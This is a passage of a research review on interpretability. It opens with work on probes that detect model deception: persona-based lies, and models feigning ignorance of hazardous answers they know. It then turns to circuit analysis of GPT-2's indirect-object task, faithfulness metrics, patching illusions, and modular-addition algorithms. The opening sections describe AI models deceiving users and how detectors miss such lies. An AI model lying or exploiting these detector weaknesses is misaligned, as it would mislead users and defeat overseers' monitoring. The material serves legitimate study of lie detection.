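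Sturgeon and colleagues also found a direction for whether the character would accept a claim, and it was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). Scores along perpendicular directions can still be related, as Ying and colleagues' weighted cosine shows. Sturgeon and colleagues also put the claims in the user's message, so their experiment shows how the model represents claims it reads, not claims it makes. Still, it suggests that during prompted role-play the activations contain information about both whether a claim is true and whether the character would accept it. A probe trained only on an honest assistant's conversations could track either.

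More intensive training can make a character's beliefs harder to dislodge. After ordinary fine-tuning on answers in character, Llama stood by the character's false beliefs 14% of the time when challenged. It did so 62% of the time after a longer procedure that also trained it on the character's values and self-descriptions. The default assistant's belief is therefore a clearer standard for judging whether a model is lying when the model has only been prompted to play a character than when it has undergone such training.

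### Identical words, one of them a lie

A detector that always followed the character's belief would miss a serious form of deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) cites the argument that a model could deceive people by adopting an ignorant character, even though "no persona is ever lying". The paper studies models that deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question after showing in earlier replies that they know it.

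They tried to detect these lies with directions that run from the average activation for honest characters to the average for deceptive ones. Adding characters who pretend not to know things improved the results on Llama, but mainly because the direction responded to the wording of a denial. Of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset, 125 were denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without using any activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916.

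To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues selected the replies that were exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. At the model's middle layer, all the character-based directions scored within the range of random directions. The three main ones did no better on Qwen, and only one of them clearly exceeded that range on Mistral.

They then built a direction from what the model knows instead of from the characters it can play. Another language model, Claude Opus, wrote 60 questions that Llama could answer and 60 that nobody could. The researchers put the same denials after each question and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials clearly on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The replies could not reveal which group an example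 belonged to, but the questions still differed in topic and form, and a text classifier could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time. A second set of more closely matched questions lowered that figure to 86% and produced a direction that passed all 11 criteria the researchers had set in advance.

### Evidence for claims about deception

Gupta and colleagues argue that research ascribing human traits to models often claims more than its evidence supports. They distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does in a particular setting, functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has a further effect, such as misleading people, and causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour occurs. A probe's AUROC does not show that a model intends to deceive, because a claim about intent needs causal-mechanistic evidence, which requires interventions and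 tests of rival explanations.

Their advice for deception probes is to check that a probe responds to lies but not to sarcasm or honest mistakes. This resembles Campbell and Fiske's requirement that measures of different traits should not correlate strongly. Role-play, recitation and games are useful for this check because the same false sentence can be a lie, a line in a play or a joke, depending on the social situation.

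Even behavioural evidence depends on how researchers measure it. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music, then asked other language models to judge its answers. For the same answers, the share classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted.

One objection is that waiting for better evidence can be dangerous, as it was when people used uncertainty to delay tobacco regulation. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as nobody presents it as proof of intent. For lie detectors, caution is a reason for strict tests, because a detector that misses lies can make people less careful than they would be without one.

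### When the behaviour itself changes

The role-play experiments used a system prompt to change the model's answers, but answers can also change when the context gives no reason for it. In *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between "he" and "she" in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that ___ had completed the repair." They then put a similar sentence in front, in which a masculine or feminine pronoun referred to the customer, whose gender carries no information about the mechanic's.

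Without the extra sentence, the choices of four of the five models correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role is. With it, the correlations mostly disappeared. In most models, the customer's pronoun then predicted the choice better than any other feature the researchers examined. Unrelated sentences, such as "The sky is blue", had less effect in every model except Llama. The study has no human comparison, so it doesn't show that people would have ignored the customer's pronoun.

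Kumar and colleagues also claim that in 19 to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, the dependence on context goes beyond a general tendency to repeat a pronoun. This claim is less secure. Each choice is coded as 1 or −1. Let *a* and *b* be the average choices of two pronouns when the sentences come in one order, and *d* and *c* the averages for the same pronouns in the other order. Under the printed formula, a pair shows such a dependence only if |*ab* − *cd*| exceeds |*a* − *d*| + |*b* − *c*|, which is impossible for numbers between −1 and 1. The reported percentages must therefore come from a different calculation.

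The simpler result is enough to create a problem for interpretability. Suppose researchers used single sentences to find a direction for gender stereotypes and showed that it affected a model's choice of pronoun for hundreds of occupations. They still would not know whether it had the same effect when the text mentioned another person. If the model's answers stopped following stereotypes in that context, a correct explanation of those answers would have to change too, and a direction whose measured value stayed the same could not explain the difference by itself.

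## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 under new prompts and new measures

Researchers have to intervene on a model's components to find out how it computes an answer. The best-known attempt examined how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, identifies the indirect object of a sentence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) attributed this task to a circuit of 26 heads, which other researchers have since retested with new prompts and new measures.

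### The task and the proposed circuit

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

The measure was the logit difference, which is Mary's logit minus John's. A logit is the score the model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. A difference of *d* means that the model gives "Mary" *e*^*d* times the probability of "John". The average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

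This measure is based only on the two names. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since other words, such as "the", could also come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because it used a stricter criterion, such as requiring the right name to be the model's first choice among all tokens.

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model follows a three-step algorithm. It identifies all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), removes any name that appears more than once, and outputs the name that is left. They sorted the 26 heads into seven groups:

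| Group | Heads | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to locate the first "John" by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
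| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Mostly copy the right name when the ordinary name movers are missing |

They found these groups by path patching, working backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output along a chosen path with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, that path carried information about which name to choose. Three late heads pushed the output towards "Mary". Four earlier heads influenced where those three attend. They traced the earlier groups the same way, back to the input.

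Other experiments tested what the heads do. When the researchers fed name tokens through the name movers, the same name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads relied more on the position of the first "John" than on the name itself. Patching in a different position at the duplicate token and induction heads lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. These results are evidence about the heads' causal role as well as their causal relevance, the distinction Hu and colleagues drew with the zebra finch.

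### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by mean-ablating the heads outside it, which means replacing each head's activation with its average over other sentences. Setting activations to zero instead can disrupt a model for irrelevant reasons, because later components may rely on the usual average. The researchers took the averages from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, which preserves information about grammar while removing information about which name appears twice.

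Let *F*(*M*) be the full model's average logit difference and *F*(*C*) the circuit's. Let *K* be a set of heads in the circuit, and let *C*∖*K* and *M*∖*K* be the circuit and the model without those heads.

| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | *F*(*C*) is close to *F*(*M*) | A gap of 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit reaches 87% of the model's score |
| Completeness | For every *K*, *F*(*C*∖*K*) is close to *F*(*M*∖*K*) | Small gaps for random sets and whole groups, but up to 3.09 for sets found by a deliberate search |
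| Minimality | For every head, there is some *K* such that removing the head as well as *K* changes the circuit's score | A change of at least 1% of the model's original score for every head |

Completeness matters because a model can do the same thing in two places. Suppose it runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that includes only the first leaves out half of what the model does. Removing the first circuit from both the explanation and the model reveals the omission, because the explanation has nothing left while the model still does the task with the second circuit.

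GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. Removing all three name mover heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A researcher who relied only on this ablation would have concluded that the heads that normally produce the answer hardly matter.

Together, the three results are less reassuring than the 87% alone. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, so judging by faithfulness alone would favour the less complete account. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit fails the hardest completeness test. It passes the minimality test, but the 1% threshold is low, and they could choose a different *K* for each head to bring out its contribution.

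### Sentences that repeat both names

In the original sentences, John's name appears twice, and he is also the subject of the last clause and the last person mentioned. These properties always occur together, so the model's answers alone can't show which of them makes it avoid his name. Wang and colleagues had evidence from the attention heads that repetition matters. They tested this by adding a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives something away, so that both names appear twice.

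The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The circuit had therefore led the researchers to a real weakness. But the proposed algorithm would have removed both names and left nothing to output, whereas the model still preferred the right name in over three quarters of the prompts.

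Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined how the model manages this. They wrote 200 prompts in which Mary appears twice and 200 in which Mary appears three times; John appears twice in every prompt. If the model suppressed the most frequent name, it would answer "John" in the second set. They measured the logit difference for the full model, the original circuit and an expanded circuit that they fitted to each new kind of prompt.

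| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Expanded circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model did worse each time Mary's name was repeated, but on average it still favoured her name. The original circuit did much better, reaching 259% of the model's score on the last set. A faithful circuit must match the model, so scoring this far above it is as much a failure as scoring far below it.

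The high score came from the ablation. On the original prompts, only the second "John" had an important path into the duplicate token heads, so the circuit includes that path and the ablation replaces the others with averages. In the new prompts, the second "Mary" should also send a signal, but the ablation removes it, so the circuit receives a signal only about John and avoids his name every time. One S-inhibition head attends about equally to the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject.

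Repeating the path patching on the new prompts identified the same 26 heads. The original circuit has 110 connections, and the expanded circuits keep all of these and add 10 for each extra "Mary". Even with the added connections, the expanded circuits reach only about 77% and 79% of the model's score.

The algorithm as first described does not hold under the new prompts. The model doesn't remove every repeated name, since the repeated "Mary" remains available as an answer. Instead, each repetition may make a name less likely, with the model outputting the name that has the weaker penalty. It isn't yet clear how the model compares the penalties. Nainani and colleagues found that the model did better when Mary was the first person mentioned, and that one previous token head attended mainly to whichever name came first. The comparison could plausibly happen in that head, but the evidence is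 mostly attention patterns.

### Stable heads and stable algorithms

A circuit can also recur in a different task. Merullo and colleagues compared the indirect-object task with one called Colored Objects in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). A Colored Objects prompt might list a red pencil, a blue cup and a green book and then ask for the colour of the cup. The tasks look different, but both require the model to choose one item from the context and ignore the distractors. In GPT-2 medium, about 78% of the heads in the two circuits were the same.

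The overlap would mean little if these heads took part in everything the model does, so Merullo and colleagues also looked at tasks without this kind of selection, such as naming a country's capital or predicting a number greater than a given one. Preliminary work found virtually no overlap with the indirect-object circuit. Campbell and Fiske asked for this kind of comparison. The evidence is limited because the researchers did not trace full circuits for the contrasting tasks and chose Colored Objects after noticing its similarity to the indirect-object task. It doesn't show how often GPT-2 reuses these heads in general.

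Curt Tigges and others followed circuits through the training of Pythia models of several sizes and reported a different kind of stability in 2024. Hu and colleagues draw on this study, among others, when they point out that an algorithm can persist even when the heads that implement it change. For example, a head that copies names early in training may stop doing so later, while another head starts copying them.

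So a finding about heads can survive a change that a finding about the algorithm doesn't, and the reverse is also possible. All the original heads remained in Nainani and colleagues' experiment but the algorithm needed revision, whereas Tigges and others found that the algorithm remained while the heads changed. A researcher who wants to monitor or edit a particular head needs the heads to be stable. A stable algorithm is more useful for predicting what a larger model will do.

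Algorithms more easily appear stable in such comparisons because people can describe them loosely. "Find the relevant name and copy it" would fit almost any model that solves the task, so its stability across models would show little. "Remove every repeated name" is specific enough to test, and it failed when Mary's name was repeated. Anyone who reports that an algorithm is stable should therefore say which observation would have counted as evidence of a different one.

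### Scores that depend on the ablation

The 87% score also depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit fixed and varied the procedure. They ablated either whole heads or only individual connections between them, replaced activations with either averages or values from a single other prompt, and either treated each token position separately or ablated at every position.

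Some combinations gave faithfulness scores above 100%, and others below 0%, where the circuit prefers the wrong name. Ablating connections at specific token positions corresponds most closely to the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed, but its median score was well above 100%. The score was higher for sentences beginning with John than with Mary, and it rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages.

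The score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which gives lower scores for this circuit.

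The two prompts in this example also show that the average can be good even when individual errors are large. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual sentences.

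Some procedures are still better than others. If a proposed circuit consists of specific connections, a test should ablate connections, so a score from ablating whole heads is weaker evidence about it. Other choices, such as between mean and zero ablation, have no correct answer because the options test different things. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so it tests how the model selects between names. Zero ablation also removes that information, so a circuit that passes must include whatever makes the model output a name at all.

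Miller and colleagues showed this in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew, because a compiler had translated a program into its weights. The model computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Swapping in the value from another input therefore changes nothing, which makes the connection seem unnecessary, but setting the value to zero destroys the position information, which makes the connection seem essential. Earlier researchers had treated the circuit found by zero ablation as correct, then penalized automated methods that swapped in values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation to define the correct circuit and to run the methods, all three methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

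No two of the seven earlier studies reviewed used exactly the same procedure to measure faithfulness. Two circuits with a faithfulness of 87% may therefore have been tested quite differently, so comparing their scores directly can mislead.

### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Patching a whole head can be too coarse if the head does several things, so some researchers patch only one direction in its activations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as intended even when the model doesn't normally use that direction.

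Their example is a network with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals *x*. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant: it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third unit passes *x* to the output.

The network's hidden units are (1, 0, 1) when *x* = 1 and (5, 0, 5) when *x* = 5. We patch the value from the second run into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden units. They become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if the input were 5, but the third unit is still 1. Patching either the first or the second unit alone would have left the output at 1. The value along the combined direction differs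 between the runs because of the first unit, and changing it affects the output because of the second.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same phenomenon in the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has a desired effect on the output. Here the desired effect was the output the model would give if the two names at the start of the sentence were swapped. They tried this in an MLP block between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution, and in the residual stream after that block. A reduction above 100% in the table means that, on average, the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one.

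| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation inside the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

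In the first two rows, replacing everything in the block slightly helped the model, but replacing one direction removed almost half of its preference for the right name. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights cancel. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the corresponding test and closely resembled the direction that the name movers read, with a cosine similarity of 0.78.

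The researchers trained the MLP direction on one set of sentences, and it still worked on others with different names, objects, places and templates. As a null model, they then replaced the block's weights with random ones, and they could still find a direction with an even stronger effect. Success in such a block is therefore poor evidence that training stored the order of the names there, a problem that the tests on new sentences did not reveal.

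Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reused the three-unit network and applied the test to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part of that unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculated that patching along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a correct explanation.

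Their result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remainder to that length. With that rescaling, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes, but so does the misleading one, because both leave the same remainder. This network has only one output, so only one direction can affect it. The example therefore shows how a dormant pathway can arise, but it can't show that the test detects one. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction between the three units is artificial, because rotating the hidden space can swap their roles.

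The case against the MLP direction has to rest on GPT-2, where the MLP blocks and attention heads are real parts of the model. Wu and colleagues regard changing 4.2% of answers there as a failure to find any structure. They also correctly point out that the logit measure can exaggerate tiny effects, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. But the model in the experiment began with odds of about 33 to 1. Reducing its average logit difference by 46.7% would bring the odds to about 6 to 1, a substantial change even if few answers flip.

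They are more persuasive about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such a direction could just force one answer. Without tests on other facts, its success is weak evidence about how the model stores locations.

Wu and colleagues' measurements of the indirect-object task agree closely with the originals. Their patches succeeded about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. The remaining disagreement is about what a successful patch establishes. The MLP patch supports the claim that changing the direction changes the output, but the failure of the whole-block patch is strong evidence against the claim that the model normally passes the order of the names through that direction. In the small network, no input can produce the patched state (3,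 2, 1), because the first and third units are always equal. It is therefore useful to check whether a patch produces activations unlike any natural ones, as well as to measure its effect.

### Interventions depend on a sample of prompts

Ablating a head measures the average effect of one change on a set of prompts, not the head's importance in general. The replacement values usually come from another set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues therefore interpret circuit discovery as evidence about the chosen ablation and prompts, which doesn't yet establish a unique location for the behaviour. For instance, ablations on prompts that mention "Mary" only once can't measure the importance of the paths from a second "Mary".

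Compensation by other heads adds to this dependence. Hu and colleagues note that the amount of compensation after an ablation varies from input to input. A head can therefore look essential on one set of prompts but not on another, even if it performs the same function on both in the intact model.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Maxime Méloux and others treat a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample, with a variance like any other estimate. They studied EAP-IG, an automated method that uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching each connection. Resampling or paraphrasing the prompts considerably changed the circuits it returned, as did changing the method's settings.

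The threshold for including connections can cause this. Suppose 100 connections have effects so close to the threshold that each has an even chance of entering the circuit. Across two runs, about 75 of them would appear at least once but only about 25 would appear both times, even though the two circuits might be equally faithful. Repeating the search on new samples and reporting how often each connection recurs would separate a stable core from these borderline cases. It would not show which circuit is right if several fit equally well, which can happen in small networks even when researchers test every input.

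New samples from the same templates also can't separate properties that the templates always combine. Even in Nainani and colleagues' prompts, John is the last person mentioned before the answer, so part of the signal against him could depend on recency. A prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John, who had driven Mary there, gave a drink to" would help test this. Both names appear twice, but Mary, the right answer, is now mentioned last. If the S-inhibition heads turned the name movers away from "Mary" here, the signal would depend at least partly on how recently a name appeared.

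## Small networks tested on every input

GPT-2 accepts far more prompts than anyone could test, so a finding that holds on every prompt tried may fail on the next one. A network that only adds two numbers from 0 to 58 has just 3,481 possible inputs, so researchers can run them all. If a finding holds on all of them, no untested input could refute it. Even then, different explanations of how the network reaches its answers can fit the results equally well.

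### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition wraps around to zero at a fixed number, much as three hours after 10 on a clock is 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already worked out how a small transformer does modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different algorithm.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock each hour takes up 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their coordinates (cosine, then sine) are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1).

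The "clock" algorithm adds the angles by multiplying coordinates, using the identities cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. The result is (0.87, 0.5), a point at 30°. The network then scores each possible answer higher the closer it lies to this point, so 1 o'clock, at 30°, scores highest.

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives (0.25, 0.07), a point inside the circle at 15°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line, or slice of the pizza, the midpoint is on. To turn the line into an answer, it doubles the angle using absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. In the example this gives (0.18, 0.09), which is at about 27°, so the nearest hour is again 1.

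The two networks that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely both added correctly, but two measurements distinguished them:

| Measurement | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetry compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the embedding of each input number. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two embeddings, so changing either has the same effect. The clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

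Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread among all pairs. The pizza network's score falls as the midpoint gets shorter. The midpoint's length is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but 0.26 for 10 and 3, although both pairs add up to 1 modulo 12. The clock network's score should not depend on the difference. Distance irrelevance is calculated from output scores alone, so the two networks behave differently even though they choose the same answers.

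The pizza algorithm fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both midpoints are at the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the pizza network to one circle, its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and for some differences between the inputs it got every sum wrong. The clock network's accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference.

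The algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. Attention makes multiplication easy, and networks with more attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those with less tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Some networks may combine the two. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles, so many networks that add perfectly use neither algorithm as described.

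McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer to numbers close together on that circle, and a few circles together identify the answer.

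So whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on the level of description. A description general enough to cover both could be too vague to test, but this one implies that the number of circles should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention.

### Thousands of explanations for one logic gate

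Zhong and colleagues could choose between two explanations because they had thought of both. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead listed every explanation of certain kinds and counted how many passed the usual tests. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Apart from added noise, the network has only four possible inputs.

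They first searched for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each circuit, they then listed every way of treating its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations. There were 45,543 ways in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and searching the network for neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions, patching the neurons' values from one input into another and checking that the output changed as the formula predicted. After excluding redundant matches, they found 159 that passed perfectly, with at least one for each formula.

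One of their worked examples shows where so many interpretations come from. In another XOR network, neurons P and Q feed into a neuron R:

| Inputs | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R could be computing "P or Q" or copying P. The two differ only when P is 0 and Q is 1, which no input produces. The meaning of P also depends on the cut-off chosen for its activation, which falls as the number of 1s in the input rises. With a low cut-off, P means "not both inputs are 1", and with a higher one it means "both inputs are 0".

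Some of these interpretations barely conflict. P has three levels of activation, and a description that allowed three levels would replace both two-valued readings. The total is therefore partly a result of requiring every neuron to be a two-valued gate. But this requirement can't account for the 85 circuits, because each is a different account of which parts of the network perform the computation.

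As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they skipped the largest circuits. The median number of matches found by starting from formulas rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either.

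Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates made no noticeable further difference. Large language models learn many tasks, which might also reduce the number of explanations, but these experiments are too small to show that. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

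### Matching any algorithm to any network

Méloux and colleagues matched each step of an algorithm to particular neurons. Distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2, is more flexible because it first rotates the activations, so a step can correspond to any set of directions. A rotation is a linear map, but the underlying theory, causal abstraction, also allows nonlinear maps. It only requires that interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

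Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the map's complexity, this requirement excludes almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, given five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with all finite texts.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
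- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

When every input has its own activation, a complicated enough map can distinguish the inputs and recode each one as two parts. One part holds the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and the other is unique to that input. Swapping the variable's value between two runs then produces a combination that no real input has. The map can translate this combination back into any activation, including one that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The test then succeeds because the map performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

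The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They used the indirect-object task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm's single variable recorded whether the names followed the pattern ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange interventions succeeded 100% of the time in networks with random weights. These networks can't do the task, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. In a smaller experiment, a network had to judge whether two pairs of inputs had the same relation (both equal or both unequal), and interventions using flexible maps succeeded over 80% of the time in random networks.

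Limiting the map to linear functions made the test largely informative again. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps improved roughly in step with the model's own ability to do the task and approached a perfect score only after full training, so the test did fail when the model had not learned the task. But this restriction is justified only if the network stores the relevant variable linearly, and there is evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

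Testing on new contexts also showed that an explanation with a perfect score was false. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences, but failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the maps' training data. A map that depends on particular names has not found a general variable for the order of names.

The two restrictions together are not always enough, because Makelov and colleagues found a misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP block that was linear and also worked on new names.

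### Cores that recur across training runs

If a single network allows many explanations, researchers can train it again and keep only what recurs. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for a small subspace of the activations that he calls a core. His method picks the directions along which the activations vary and to which the output is sensitive. A core is sufficient if the network still does the task when only the core remains, and necessary if removing it reduces performance to about chance.

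In the simplest experiment, Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers from different seeds to predict a sequence that moves between four states. The probability of each next state depended only on the current one. In every network, a three-dimensional core within the 64-dimensional activations was both necessary and sufficient. The cores lay in different places, and their overlap of 0.02 to 0.04 was no more than expected for unrelated subspaces of that size. But a linear map could translate one core into another with correlations of about 0.99.

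Schiffman also fitted a linear map from each core's position at one step to its position at the next. The map's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions, closely matched those of the process that generated the data. He suggests that cores may reflect this process much as an internal model would.

A two-state example shows why the match is weaker evidence than it looks. State A is followed by A 90% of the time, and state B by B 80% of the time. A network represents A by the number 5 and B by the number 2. The sequence spends two thirds of its time in A, so the average is 4, and the deviations from it are 1 for A and −2 for B. After A, the expected deviation at the next step is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. After B, it is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4. Both are 0.7 times the current deviation, which matches the eigenvalue that describes this process, but any two different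 numbers would have given the same result.

The eigenvalues therefore come from the data if the network keeps the states distinct. The same is true of the other similarities in the four-state experiment, because four distinct points span at most three dimensions, and a linear map can usually turn one such set into another. A network with random weights might pass these comparisons, so it is the obvious null model. The ablations are better evidence because they show that the trained networks use their cores, but they don't show how the networks compute with them.

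Modular addition gives a more mixed result. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add modulo 53. They memorised the training sums long before they suddenly learned to do new ones, at around epoch 800. At that point, the linear map for "add 1" became a set of rotations in all three networks. The task again forces part of this result, because adding 1 fifty-three times leads back to the starting number, and the linear map must do the same if it is accurate. But the rotations were absent while the networks had only memorised their training data, so the measurement can distinguish memorising from a general solution, though not the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm, since both use circles.

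The task does not determine the speeds of the rotations, and these differed between the networks. The size of the core also depended partly on when training stopped. With continued weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the core grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions as the networks added redundant rotations. It stayed compact when Schiffman switched the penalty off after the networks had learned to generalise.

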